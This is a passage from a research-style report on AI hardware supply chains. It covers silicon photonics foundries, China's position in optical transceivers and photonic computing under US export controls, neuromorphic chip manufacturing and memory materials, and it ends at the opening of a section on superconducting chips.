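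The US government is buying influence over GlobalFoundries as well as manufacturing capacity. Abu Dhabi's state investor, Mubadala, has long been the company's main shareholder, but GlobalFoundries expects the US government to own about 7% of it once all its agreements with the government are final (Johansen, 2026, *GlobalFoundries Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*). The company has also agreed with the Commerce Department to redirect $955 million of an existing subsidy towards photonics, related chips and packaging. In July it signed a letter of intent for a possible $300 million award for silicon photonics (Li, 2026, *GlobalFoundries lands US$300M CHIPS backing for AI silicon photonics*).

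China's lines are smaller or less proven. CUMEC in Chongqing, SITRI in Shanghai and a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Beijing process 200-millimetre silicon photonic wafers for outside designers, mostly for research and small batches. Sintone, a Beijing company, planned a production line for 2023, but its status was unclear when CSIS wrote about it. Innolight, a leading Chinese maker of optical modules, works with Tower on new products (Photonics Online's *Tower Semiconductor And Innolight Advance High-Performance Near-Package Optics For AI Infrastructure*). It would have less reason to work with Tower if a Chinese foundry could offer the same quality and volume.

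The research lines at Imec in Belgium and AIM Photonics in Albany, New York, process 300-millimetre wafers and let several customers share one, so a university or start-up can get a few dozen chips without paying for a full production run. Their equipment resembles a commercial foundry's, but they aren't set up to ship thousands of wafers a month at a steady yield. A company that outgrows them usually has to adapt its design to another factory's process.

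### How tight is capacity?

Tower has sold more silicon photonics for 2027 than it can currently make. In May, Tower Semiconductor (2026) announced contracts worth $1.3 billion for that year, more than the $1.1 billion annual rate it hopes to reach by the end of 2026. Customers had paid $290 million in advance and had committed to buy more in 2028 than in 2027. Some contracts run through 2029.

Demand comes overwhelmingly from data-centre links. TSMC's K.C. Hsu expects demand for optical transceivers to push silicon photonics past a 50% market share in 2027 (Han, 2026, *TSMC sees SiPh going mainstream in 2027*). GlobalFoundries plans to triple its capacity during 2027. Brokers cited by 赵 expect TSMC to reach 25,000 photonic wafers a month by 2028. Their timetable looks optimistic, because they expected TSMC to reach 10,000 in the second quarter of 2026, but the article still put capacity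 at 500 near the end of that quarter.

Foundries can add capacity fairly quickly because the equipment is old. Tower Semiconductor is reopening a factory in Arai, Japan, that has been shut since 2022, and expects it to be ready for 300-millimetre silicon photonics by late 2027, about a year and a half after the announcement (James, 2026, *Tower Semiconductor revives shuttered Panasonic-era fab in $3 billion Japan photonics expansion*). The Japanese government is contributing $1 billion in grants (Constantin, 2026, *Tower Semiconductor puts $3bn into Japan*). However, Intel, which agreed in 2023 to make 300-millimetre wafers in New Mexico for Tower's customers, has since told Tower that it does not intend to do so.

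A photonic computing company needs few wafers by comparison. Suppose each of its processors uses four photonic chips of 350 square millimetres. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 165 of these chips, enough for 40 processors if every chip works, so 100 wafers would supply 4,000 processors. The company's difficulty is getting a foundry to spend engineering time on an unusual design while transceiver makers are paying years in advance.

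### Could photonics take China round the lithography controls?

CSIS's *Controlling Light* sets out the case that photonics might let China build a machine that rivals a leading GPU without EUV lithography, which it cannot buy. Photonic chips don't need EUV, and if light does most of the arithmetic, the electronics beside it might also come from an older production line. Some influential Chinese economists hope this will work. One of them, Chen Wenling, described photonic chips in 2023 as a chance "to change lanes and overtake". The chief executive of Lightelligence, an American photonics company with Chinese funding, claimed that photonics could give 28-nanometre electronics the performance of 7-nanometre chips.

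On paper the gain could be large. CSIS notes that matrix multiplication makes up over 90% of the operations when a neural network runs. If light speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.9 and infinitely fast optics, S is 10. Even if older electronics took three times as long on the remaining tenth of the work, the machine would be 3.3 times as fast as the original. But the formula leaves out converting signals and fetching weights from memory, which are the main uses of time and energy in a photonic processor.

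CSIS's most striking example is ACCEL, a vision chip from Tsinghua University. SMIC reportedly made it on a decades-old 180-nanometre process, and its designers claimed 3,000 times the speed and 4 million times the energy efficiency of a top GPU on certain vision tasks. But ACCEL is not a silicon photonic chip in the usual sense. Light from a scene passes through a patterned plate, which does most of the calculation, and lands on an electronic sensor, which is the part SMIC's process made. The plate's pattern is permanent, so ACCEL does not have to load weights into its optics, but it also cannot change them. It sorted images into a few classes, with 82% accuracy on a three-way test. A language model has billions of weights and cannot run on such a device.

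Lightmatter's processor is a fairer test, because it runs standard neural networks. CSIS reported that it paired 90-nanometre photonics with 12-nanometre electronics. The version Lightmatter described in *Nature* in 2025 has four photonic chips and two electronic ones in a single package. Together they contain about a million optical components and 50 billion transistors, close to the 54 billion transistors in Nvidia's A100, an ordinary GPU from 2020.

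The processor draws 78 watts of electrical power and uses 1.6 watts of light. Lasers typically turn 10 to 20% of their electricity into useful light, so they would need another 8 to 16 watts. The electrical share of the total is then between

78 / (78 + 16) = 83% and 78 / (78 + 8) = 91%

Some of the 78 watts drives components on the photonic chips, so the electronics' share is somewhat lower. But most of the power goes to parts that would improve with a better transistor process.

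At 65.5 trillion operations per second, the energy for each is

78 / (65.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 picojoules

or half that if Lightmatter counts a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, where Nvidia counts two. At full speed the A100 uses about 1.3 picojoules per 16-bit operation and the H100 of 2022 about 0.7. Those figures include the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory, which Lightmatter's package doesn't have. Photonics did let 12-nanometre electronics roughly match a 7-nanometre GPU in energy, as CSIS suggested it could, but the processor did at most 42% as many operations per second as the A100 and was not clearly more efficient than the H100.

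China could probably build something similar without EUV, since SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips. But American controls on chipmaking equipment target production at 16 to 14 nanometres and below, which includes 12-nanometre electronics. A Chinese photonic processor would therefore compete with ordinary AI chips for scarce production lines. Moving the electronics to 28 nanometres would avoid that. If the move doubled their energy consumption, which is a cautious guess, each operation would use 1.2 to 2.4 picojoules, not counting the lasers or any external memory.

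CSIS warned that optical computing might be years or decades away, and saw links between chips as the more immediate use of photonics. Huawei has since used such links in its CloudMatrix 384 system, which joins 384 processors with thousands of optical transceivers. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the system delivered about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, while drawing nearly four times the electricity. Huawei made up for weaker chips by using more of them, so it still depended on factories that could make advanced electronics.

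## Does China's lead in optical transceivers carry over to photonic AI hardware?

Chinese companies earn about 60% of the world's revenue from data-centre transceivers and similar optical parts. Their experience in aligning, packaging and testing these parts would help in making photonic computers. But it is of little use in designing a processor that calculates with light, or in writing its software. Chinese transceiver makers also import the fastest lasers and signal-processing chips, mostly from American suppliers.

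### What is inside a transceiver?

A pluggable transceiver is a metal module about as long as a finger. To send data, a signal-processing chip cleans up the electrical signal from the network switch, a modulator uses that signal to vary a laser's light, and lenses or waveguides direct the light into a fibre. To receive data, a detector turns incoming light into a current, and the same chip recovers the ones and zeros from it.

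One channel carries

R = B × log₂ M

bits per second, where B is the number of light signals per second and M the number of brightness levels. Fast transceivers use four levels, so each signal carries two bits, and 200 gigabits per second takes 100 billion signals. Each lasts only 10 picoseconds and blurs into the next. The chip therefore compares several neighbouring signals to work out which level the sender meant.

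| Part | Main makers |
|---|---|
| Laser | American and Japanese companies for the fastest types; Chinese companies for slower and steady ones |
| Modulator | The laser maker, if it is built into the laser; otherwise a silicon photonics foundry |
| Detector | Specialist companies in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and China |
| Signal-processing chip | Broadcom and Marvell (both American), with TSMC as manufacturer |
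| Lenses and fibre connectors | Largely Chinese suppliers, such as TFC in Suzhou |
| Housing and final assembly | Chinese companies and contract manufacturers in Thailand and elsewhere in Asia |

### Who makes transceivers, and where?

Innolight, the largest maker, had 34% of world revenue from data-centre optical components in the first quarter of 2026, up from 25% a year earlier, according to the research firm Cignal AI (2026). Innolight and its Chinese rivals Eoptolink and HG Genuine together had 51%, and all Chinese suppliers had about 60%. By other counts, Chinese companies have two thirds of the transceiver market (Counterpoint Research), and Innolight has about 27% of the market for data-centre transceivers (Electronics360). TrendForce estimates that Chinese companies will have 56% of contract manufacturing capacity in 2026, as reported by I-Connect007.

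A 60% share puts the Herfindahl index by country at 3,600 or more, at least twice the threshold for high concentration. China's position is probably stronger in the newest modules. Innolight had over 40% of the market for 800-gigabit modules in 2025 and an estimated 50 to 70% for 1.6-terabit ones, according to Xinhua's *From optical modules to chips* (2026).

American data centres are the main customers for Chinese optical transceivers. The United States provided 57% of Innolight's revenue in 2025 and 62% in the first quarter of 2026, according to company filings quoted in 王智远's *禁中国光模块先伤到美国自己* (2026). Eoptolink earned 96% of its revenue outside China. Google needs more than 6 million modules of 800 gigabits or faster in 2026, and TrendForce expected Innolight and Eoptolink to win nearly 80% of those orders, according to 观察者网's *美国要禁中国光模块，微软先急了* (2026). DIGITIMES's *Zhongji InnoLight revenue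 and profit more than double in 3Q26* (2026) reports that Innolight's revenue reached 27.8 billion yuan ($4.17 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, up 172% on a year earlier.

Chinese companies have moved some production abroad. Eoptolink opened the second phase of its Thai factory in early 2025, and Innolight is also expanding in Thailand. HG Genuine's parent company has plants in Thailand, Vietnam and Hungary. The American maker Applied Optoelectronics (AOI) produces modules in Texas, Taiwan and Ningbo, China, so a transceiver's brand doesn't reliably indicate where it was made.

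American companies helped create China's lead in optical transceivers. After the internet bubble burst in 2000, Finisar, JDSU and others moved manufacturing to Asia to save money. By 2020 many American and Japanese suppliers had left the transceiver business, and in 2021 China's ten largest optical suppliers together earned more than their Western competitors for the first time.

### Which skills carry over?

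Assembly is the clearest case. Suppose each channel needs one delicate optical attachment, which succeeds with probability p. A module with n channels then works with probability

Y = pⁿ

If each channel independently has a 99% chance of working, 92% of eight-channel modules work, but only 53% of 64-channel devices do. Raising the chance per channel to 99.9% increases the 64-channel figure to 94%. Manufacturers improve this per-channel yield through better machines, earlier testing and long practice, and Chinese transceiver companies get more of that practice than anyone else. In March 2026, HG Genuine's parent launched a 12.8-terabit module, with eight times the capacity of a 1.6-terabit module. At 200 gigabits per channel, it would need 64 channels, the same as the number of inputs on a 64 × 64 photonic processor.

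This experience is hard to acquire quickly. Counterpoint Research judges that Coherent and Lumentum have advanced designs but lack the cleanrooms, automated packaging and yields to take over Innolight's and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months. New production lines also have to pass customers' tests, which take two or three quarters even for an established supplier. A study cited by 观察者网 found that the American photonics industry would need about 42,000 more technicians by 2030.

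Photonic computing also requires much greater precision. A transceiver only has to distinguish four brightness levels, but a photonic computer that reads its results to 8 bits has to distinguish 256. Over the same brightness range, those levels are 85 times closer together, so noise would have to shrink by the same factor to keep the same safety margin. Optical links also send extra bits so that the receiver can correct errors, whereas a photonic sum arrives as a single brightness with nothing to check it against. Neural networks tolerate some error, but designers still have to measure and correct small differences among thousands of components.

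A photonic computer also needs more complex software than a transceiver, which has only simple control software and never runs a customer's program. The photonic computer's software must divide a neural network into pieces that fit the array, load the weights at the right moment and correct them as the chip warms up.

Even China's packaging advantage may not last, because co-packaged optics shifts some packaging work to chipmakers such as TSMC. But pluggable modules will remain in use for years. Goldman Sachs expects their market to grow tenfold even if co-packaged optics reaches 29% of links on Nvidia's new platform in 2028.

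### The parts China imports

Innolight says in its annual report that it mainly imports its EMLs (lasers with a built-in modulator) for speeds of 200 gigabits per second and above. McKinsey estimates that only 15 to 50% of these lasers work when they come off the production line, which gives established makers a large cost advantage. Innolight's suppliers of fast electronic chips are also mostly foreign.

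China has made more progress with continuous-wave lasers, which many silicon photonic transceivers use instead of EMLs. Yuanjie Semiconductor, in Shaanxi province, already sells these lasers in volume. By 2025 it had also announced a 200-gigabit EML, but a new laser must pass customers' reliability tests before it can replace an import.

Photonic computers use steady lasers too, but they need powerful ones, which are harder to make. *China's Indium Phosphide Surge* (Global Semi Research, 2026) reports that a 3-inch wafer may yield just over 200 lasers of 400 milliwatts, several times fewer than at 70 milliwatts. Supplying the 1.6 watts of light in Lightmatter's processor would take four of the stronger lasers or 23 of the weaker ones. A Chinese company short of powerful lasers could therefore use more of the weaker ones, but it would have more parts to align.

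Signal-processing chips are harder to replace. The newest ones come from TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which Chinese foundries cannot match. Some modules omit the chip and use the network switch to clean up the signal, but this works best over short distances, and Broadcom also dominates the market for fast switch chips. A photonic computer doesn't need the same chip, but it needs fast circuits to convert numbers into voltages and back, and designing them takes similar skills.

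On 2 November 2026 Marvell announced plans to buy Lumentum for about $115 billion. If the deal closes in 2028 as planned, one American company will make both of the parts that Chinese transceiver makers find hardest to replace. The merger would probably need approval from China's competition regulator because of its size and because both companies do business in China.

### Lightelligence as a test case

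China's leading photonic computing company, Lightelligence, did not come from the transceiver industry, which suggests that making transceivers does not lead naturally to photonic computing. Its founder, Yichen Shen, worked on photonic neural networks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in the same research effort that produced Lightmatter. The company began in Boston and now has its headquarters in Shanghai.

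Lightelligence introduced its PACE processor in 2021 and described a version of it in *Nature* in 2025. That version has a 64 × 64 array, more than 16,000 optical components and a clock speed of up to 1 gigahertz, which gives

64 × 64 × 10⁹ ≈ 4.1 trillion multiplications per second

An Nvidia A100 can do about 38 times as many operations per second, at 16-bit precision, as Lightelligence's photonic accelerator, PACE. PACE's strength is its response time of about 3 nanoseconds per cycle, which matters when each step depends on the last. Lightelligence demonstrated it on Ising problems, which involve finding the best combination of many linked yes-or-no choices. According to CSIS, the company claims that PACE runs 25 to 100 times as fast as a leading GPU, but the claim applies only to certain demanding tasks of this kind, not to language models.

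Lightelligence's next product, Hummingbird, used light mainly to carry data between parts of an electronic AI processor. TSMC made the processor on a 28-nanometre process, which is well within the ability of Chinese foundries. CSIS noted that Lightelligence claimed better speed and efficiency than its competitors in some tasks but published no measurements. In 2025 the company extended its use of optical links with LightSphere X, a system that connects GPUs from the Chinese designer Biren through optical switches. The telecoms company ZTE was also a partner. Biren has been on an American trade blacklist since 2023, so faster links are one of the few ways it can still get more performance from its chips.

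Investors are enthusiastic about Lightelligence, which raised HK$2.53 billion (about $324 million) when it listed in Hong Kong on 28 April 2026 and whose shares closed 384% above the offer price, according to Chen (2026), in *Lightelligence IPO Surges 383% in Hong Kong Debut*. That valued the company at roughly HK$78 billion. *Lightelligence’s HK$2.5bn IPO on HKEX* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the company listed under Chapter 18C, a set of rules Hong Kong created for young technology companies that may have little revenue. The share price reflects hopes for AI hardware in general and is weak evidence of whether PACE can compete with a GPU. Innolight's profit in the third quarter alone was about four times the amount Lightelligence raised.

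Lightmatter has also moved into optical links. In March 2026 it announced a component for co-packaged optics that carries 1.6 terabits per second over a single fibre. Both companies started with computing and found a nearer-term market in the business that Innolight leads.

### What has Washington done?

By mid-November 2026, the United States had taken several steps against Chinese transceiver makers but had not banned their products. In October 2025 the Pentagon's deputy head, Stephen Feinberg, recommended adding Innolight and Eoptolink to its list of Chinese military companies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026). The Pentagon added Innolight in June 2026, and the company denied any military role. The listing does not stop private companies from buying Innolight's modules, but such listings often precede limits on government purchases.

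Import restrictions would come from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise communications equipment before anyone can sell it in the United States. The FCC refuses new authorisations for equipment on its Covered List, but it can add to that list only after a finding from national security agencies. In July it extended its rules to equipment that contains chips or similar components from listed companies. *FCC 26-50 extends US tech controls to chips, optical transceivers* (Li, 2026) describes a framework that also covers software, ownership of the design and place of production. A company would not necessarily avoid such rules by moving final assembly to Thailand.

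On 4 August Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models. Officials feared that Beijing could use the devices to steal data, install malware or disrupt data centres. Chinese stockbrokers reply that a transceiver only converts signals and stores no customer data. This addresses the fear of theft better than the fear of disruption, because a module also contains software that could shut down its link.

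The FCC's final equipment rules in September left transceivers out, according to 아이뉴스24's *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외* (2026), but work on the separate ban continued. AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026) reports that Microsoft and other companies have lobbied against the ban, and that officials are considering limiting it to modules of 3.2 terabits per second. Manufacturers don't expect to mass-produce those until 2028. A bipartisan bill introduced in September would keep Chinese transceivers out of sensitive federal systems, but the Senate version wouldn't take effect until five years after becoming law and would allow exceptions.

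Any ban also has to define a Chinese transceiver. A rule based on the place of manufacture could admit Innolight's modules from Thailand and exclude AOI's from Ningbo. A rule based on ownership would do the opposite.

China's main relevant measure is its licensing of indium phosphide, which affects foreign laser makers rather than buyers of finished modules.

### Who would lose if the trade stopped?

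The case for Chinese leverage is that a lot of expensive equipment depends on a fairly cheap part. Goldman Sachs forecasts shipments of more than 25 million 1.6-terabit modules in 2026, and HG Genuine's parent expects that market to exceed $30 billion, which implies a price of about $1,200 each. A GPU needs roughly six fast modules, which would cost about $7,200, and a shortage of them can make a processor worth several times as much useless. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, an American lobby group that opposes the ban, warns that AI chips companies have already bought could sit idle.

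Other suppliers could not fill the gap soon. Goldman expects at least 59 million modules of 800 gigabits and 1.6 terabits to ship in 2026. TrendForce estimates that Innolight, Eoptolink and a third exporter, CIG, have 46% of world manufacturing capacity. If that share holds for these modules, the three make about 27 million of them. AOI can make about 330,000 a month, or 4 million a year. It plans to reach a million a month by the end of 2027, with less than a third of them made in Texas. Shortages of transformers and cables, which data centres are also buying, have already delayed some of its new lines.

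China's immediate loss would be smaller in money but severe for a few companies. At its first-quarter share of American sales, Innolight would lose about $2.6 billion of revenue a quarter. By comparison, Microsoft alone invested $45 billion in its latest quarter. But Innolight has no other market of that size, and customers that spent two years qualifying new suppliers would have little reason to return. Beijing would give up one of its most successful export industries for leverage it could probably use only once.

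The United States could also retaliate by stopping sales of fast lasers and signal-processing chips. Innolight would then struggle to make its best modules for anyone, including Chinese customers. In *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026), Neil Shah of Counterpoint argues that the market cannot be split neatly by geography. His argument holds for the fastest modules in 2026, since neither country both makes all the parts and assembles enough modules. It may be less true by 2028, when new American factories are due to be running and Chinese lasers may have passed more customers' tests.

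Lightelligence would be less exposed than Innolight to an American embargo. Its processors need steady lasers in small numbers, and a Chinese foundry could make 28-nanometre electronics for them. The GPUs it connects with light would be harder to replace.

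## Does neuromorphic hardware need anything that ordinary chips do not?

Neuromorphic chips need no lasers or special crystals, and only a few laboratory circuits made of superconductors need refrigerators. Most neuromorphic chips are digital, and ordinary foundries make them, usually on production lines several generations old. Analogue designs store their weights in memory cells that contain elements such as hafnium or tellurium. But a wafer holds only milligrams of these elements, and foundries in several countries already sell the cells.

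### Which factories make the digital chips?

A digital neuromorphic chip consists of the same transistors and wires as any other processor, so the factory needs no new material or machine.

| Chip | Designer | Process | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | Intel, United States | Intel 4 | Intel |
| NorthPole | IBM, United States | 12 nm | GlobalFoundries |
| SpiNNaker2 | Dresden and Manchester universities | 22 nm | GlobalFoundries, in Dresden |
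| Darwin3 | Zhejiang University, China | 22 nm | GlobalFoundries |
| Tianjic | Tsinghua University, China | 28 nm | Probably UMC, Taiwan |
| Akida | BrainChip, Australia | 28 nm | TSMC |

Of these, only Loihi 2 depends on EUV lithography. Intel built it on an early version of Intel 4, its first process to use EUV (Cutress, 2021, *Intel Rolls Out New Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Chip*). The newer process saves space. Loihi 2 fits a million neurons on 31 square millimetres, while the Darwin3 chip needs about five times the area per neuron (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2023, *Darwin3*).

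Energy use depends less on the manufacturing process. It is usually measured as the energy of one synaptic operation, in which a neuron adds the weight of one incoming pulse to its running total. Ma and colleagues give 1.5 picojoules for ANP-I, a tiny 28-nanometre research chip, 5.5 for Darwin3 and 23.6 for Intel's first Loihi, a 14-nanometre chip. The ranking is rough because the Loihi figure comes from a simulation and designers count operations differently, but the figures do show that a chip made on an older production line can be efficient.

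China's largest neuromorphic computer depends on an American chipmaker, GlobalFoundries. Darwin Monkey, which Zhejiang University unveiled in 2025, contains 960 Darwin3 chips, which Ma and colleagues designed for the company's 22-nanometre process. GlobalFoundries runs that process in Dresden, so the American and German governments could each have tried to stop the sale of the chips. Zhejiang University's *World’s first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU* (2025) credits "domestic wafer manufacturing", but this probably refers to the silicon base that connects 64 chips in each server.

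GlobalFoundries' process also starts from an unusual wafer, with a thin film of silicon on a layer of glass. The French company Soitec makes most of these wafers, using ions to slice the film off a crystal, much as manufacturers do with lithium niobate. But designers could adapt a chip like Darwin3 to an ordinary 28-nanometre process, which doesn't need these wafers and which Chinese foundries run in volume. The work would take a year or two, and the chip would probably use some extra power.

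A government would also struggle to notice orders this small. A wafer of diameter d holds roughly

N = πd² / (4S) − πd / √(2S)

chips of area S, where the second term allows for the incomplete chips around the edge. For Darwin3, with d = 300 and S = 359 millimetres squared, N is about 160. Darwin Monkey therefore took about six wafers if every chip worked, and the chips in Intel's Hala Point would fit on about half a wafer.

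IBM's NorthPole chip avoids another of today's chokepoints, high-bandwidth memory. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes how IBM keeps all of a model's weights and intermediate results in the 224 megabytes of memory on each chip. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that NorthPole is up to five times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100 on image recognition, although the H100 is made on a much newer process.

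IBM's NorthPole needs far more foundry output than a GPU to run the same language model. A model with 8 billion weights takes 84 NorthPole cards, and DeBole and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion, would take 440 cards, each with one 800-square-millimetre chip. Those chips would fill about seven wafers. gpt-oss-120b fits in the memory of a single H100, whose processor is about the same size as one NorthPole chip. In return, NorthPole answers each user very quickly, producing a new word or part of a word every 2.8 milliseconds with the 8-billion-weight model.

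A country that could not buy high-bandwidth memory might accept that trade. China would then face American controls on chipmaking equipment, which cover 12-nanometre production. On a 28-nanometre line instead, the memory would take up nearly twice the area. IBM's servers also contain Intel processors, network adapters from Nvidia's Mellanox and ordinary memory modules, so they still depend on much of the existing supply chain.

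Future neuromorphic designs may depend more on EUV machines. *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new kind of chip, possibly a neuromorphic one. Intel would presumably make it on its newest process, which uses EUV.

### How a grid of memory cells multiplies

Analogue designs do the arithmetic inside the memory itself. One set of wires carries the inputs as voltages, a second set crosses it and collects currents, and a memory cell at each crossing lets some current through. How much it lets through is its conductance G, the inverse of its resistance, and this represents the weight. Ohm's law gives the current through a cell as

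I = G × V

which is the product of a weight and an input. Kirchhoff's current law states that the currents flowing into a wire add up, so the total on each collecting wire is a sum of products.

Suppose the weights are 3 and 1 for the first output and 2 and 4 for the second, and the inputs are 2 and 1. Let 10 microsiemens (µS, a unit of conductance) represent a weight of 1, and 0.1 volts an input of 1. The two collecting wires then carry

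I₁ = 30 µS × 0.2 V + 10 µS × 0.1 V = 6 + 1 = 7 µA

I₂ = 20 µS × 0.2 V + 40 µS × 0.1 V = 4 + 4 = 8 µA

The right answers are 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 and 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 8, so each microampere counts as 1. The grid does all four multiplications at once, and a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells would do a million. To represent a negative weight, designers use two cells and subtract one current from the other.

Signal conversion uses much of the energy and noise limits the accuracy, as in a photonic computer. A cell that stores 4 bits has to hold one of 16 conductance levels. If the levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 45 µS, they are 3 µS apart, and a drift of 1.5 µS is enough for one weight to be misread as the next.

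### What are the cells made of?

Factories build most of these cells among the wires above the transistors, so the transistors can stay the same. They add the special layers by sputtering or by atomic layer deposition. In sputtering, argon ions knock atoms off a solid block, called a target, and the atoms settle on the wafer. In atomic layer deposition, two gases react with the surface in turn, and each cycle adds about a tenth of a nanometre.

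| Memory | How a cell stores a value | Special materials | Deposition | Who offers it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistive | A voltage forms or breaks a conducting thread through an oxide | Hafnium or tantalum oxide | Either method | TSMC, GlobalFoundries, UMC, DB HiTek |
| Phase-change | Heat switches a film between a glassy state and a crystal that conducts better | Germanium, antimony, tellurium | Sputtering | STMicroelectronics, mainly for its own chips |
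| Magnetic | Current passes more easily when two magnetic layers point the same way | Cobalt, iron, boron, magnesium oxide, platinum, ruthenium | Sputtering of many very thin layers | TSMC, Samsung, GlobalFoundries, UMC |
| Ferroelectric | A voltage flips the electric polarity of a crystal | Hafnium and zirconium oxides | Atomic layer deposition | No large foundry as a standard product; older lead-based types from a few chipmakers |

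Magnetic cells are the least suited to analogue arithmetic. They have only two states, and one typically conducts just two or three times as well as the other, so each cell stores a single bit. Resistive and phase-change cells can hold several levels of conductance.

TechInsights' *Embedded & Emerging Memory Technology Roadmap* (2026) lists nine companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States with commercial magnetic or resistive memory. Most of their customers use it to store software in ordinary chips. TSMC's resistive cells, for example, are in products from Nordic and STMicroelectronics, according to TechInsights' *TSMC’s Embedded Resistive Random-access Memory (eReRAM) Technology*.

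### Could a shortage of these materials matter?

Phase-change memory looks the most exposed, because China controls exports of germanium, antimony and tellurium. But the quantities are minute. The usual alloy has two atoms of germanium and two of antimony for every five of tellurium, and a density of about 6.2 grams per cubic centimetre. A film 50 nanometres thick over a whole 300-millimetre wafer weighs

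m = π × 15² × 0.000005 × 6.2 ≈ 0.022 grams

The alloy on each wafer contains about 3 milligrams of germanium, 5 of antimony and 14 of tellurium, so a million wafers would carry 22 kilograms of it. Even if sputtering wasted nine tenths of the alloy, making them would take only about 30 kilograms of germanium, and the world produces roughly 200 tonnes a year.

The other metals are no more worrying. A 10-nanometre film of hafnium oxide contains about 6 milligrams of hafnium per wafer, or 6 kilograms for a million wafers. The world refines tens of tonnes of hafnium a year, largely in France and the United States. Chipmakers have used hafnium oxide in ordinary transistors since 2007, and tantalum around copper wires for longer, so they already have suppliers of both metals. Most platinum and ruthenium comes from South Africa, but the layers in a magnetic cell are so thin that a million wafers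 would contain less than 10 kilograms of the two combined.

The equipment for making magnetic cells is harder to replace. A cell can have more than twenty layers, some only a few atoms thick, and the factory has to deposit them without breaking the vacuum. The main makers of machines that do this are Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron and Canon Anelva in Japan. The US and Japanese governments could jointly restrict exports of these machines. Designers of analogue AI chips would lose little, however, because resistive cells suit their chips better and need only a few layers.

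Manufacturing experience also takes time to build. GlobalFoundries bought a resistive-memory technology from the Japanese company Renesas in early 2023, and RRAM-Info's *GlobalFoundries announced that its 22FDX+ with RRAM technology is now available* reports that volume production was due in 2026. Three years is a long wait for a start-up, but it is much shorter than the decades it took to develop EUV machines, and other factories can license a working memory cell design. For example, the Israeli company Weebit Nano has put its resistive memory on production lines at DB HiTek in South Korea and on GlobalFoundries wafers (Weebit Nano's *Weebit ReRAM foundry developments presented at FMS*). It also signed a licence with Texas Instruments in late 2025, according to StorageNewsletter's *Weebit Nano secures a license agreement with Texas Instruments* (2025).

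AI companies currently buy too little of this memory for a supply cut-off to have much effect. Weebit's revenue was A$4.4 million in its 2025 financial year, according to All About Circuits, and the first customer it disclosed makes a chip for managing batteries (SemiWiki). Two AI companies signed up in the third quarter of 2026, but only to explore computing in the memory (RRAM-Info (2026)).

The American company TetraMem is closer to an AI product. In October 2026 it finished designing a 12-nanometre chip that holds up to 64 million 4-bit weights in resistive cells, according to Peddie (2026), in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*. A language model with 3 billion weights would need 47 of these chips. TetraMem's target is 50 to 80 trillion operations per second per watt, but the chip had not yet come back from the factory. An earlier test chip, made with SK hynix and the University of Southern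 California, was promisingly efficient but did not demonstrate the design's full potential, according to Shilov (2026), in *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency*.

### What has China built on older lines?

China's strongest neuromorphic results come from chips made on 22 to 40 nanometre processes. Darwin Monkey has over two billion neurons, almost twice as many as Hala Point. It draws about 2,000 watts, while Intel says Hala Point draws up to 2,600. Zhejiang University reports that Darwin Monkey simulates animal brains and runs a "DeepSeek brain-inspired large model", but does not give the model's size or speed. The machine has about 100 billion synapses, each storing one weight, so it probably could not hold DeepSeek's full R1 model of 2025, which has 671 billion weights.

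The measurements of one Darwin server also need care. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *DarwinWafer*, give a peak of 64 trillion synaptic operations per second, 4.9 picojoules for each and a total power of 100 watts. At that energy, the peak rate would draw

64 × 10¹² × 4.9 × 10⁻¹² ≈ 314 watts

so the three figures cannot all describe the same run.

In 2019, Tsinghua's 28-nanometre Tianjic chip steered and balanced a riderless bicycle while recognising voice commands and avoiding obstacles (Pei, Deng and colleagues, *Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture*, 2019). Its successor, TianjicX, reaches 3.2 trillion operations per second per watt (Tsinghua University, *TianjicX, a Brain-Inspired Chip with Rich Spatiotemporal Elasticity*, 2026), compared with about 2.8 trillion for an H100 at 8-bit precision. The TianjicX figure leaves out the current that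 transistors leak when idle, and the chip is far too small for a large language model, but the comparison suggests that careful design can make up for several generations of manufacturing.

In 2026, a Chinese team presented an analogue phase-change chip that models how surfaces such as the brain's folded cortex change shape. *China unveils memristor chip for real-time neural dynamics* (Yu, 2026) reports that it works on a scale of milliseconds, while earlier accelerators needed hundreds of milliseconds for each step. Phase-change cells slowly lose conductance after programming, which normally spoils the stored weights. *Turning a Flaw into Feature* (Maier, 2026) describes what appears to be the same chip, made on a 40-nanometre process, and explains that the team used this drift in setting the size of each time step.

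Chinese researchers have also built a 28-nanometre resistive array for AI calculations, and TrendForce reports that Xianxin Technology already mass-produces a 28-nanometre display chip with built-in resistive memory in Beijing. That memory stores picture corrections for televisions, so the manufacturer would still have to show that the cells can hold many conductance levels accurately enough for a neural network.

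## Who can manufacture superconducting digital chips?

Superconducting digital chips need a factory that can make Josephson junctions, whereas most neuromorphic chips can come from an ordinary production line. About eight lines worldwide make digital circuits from these junctions or are being developed to do so, and three of them are in the United States. There are so few mainly because hardly anyone buys the chips. China has its own line in Shanghai, and the Belgian research centre Imec is adapting the process to equipment that many ordinary foundries already own.

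### How a junction handles a bit

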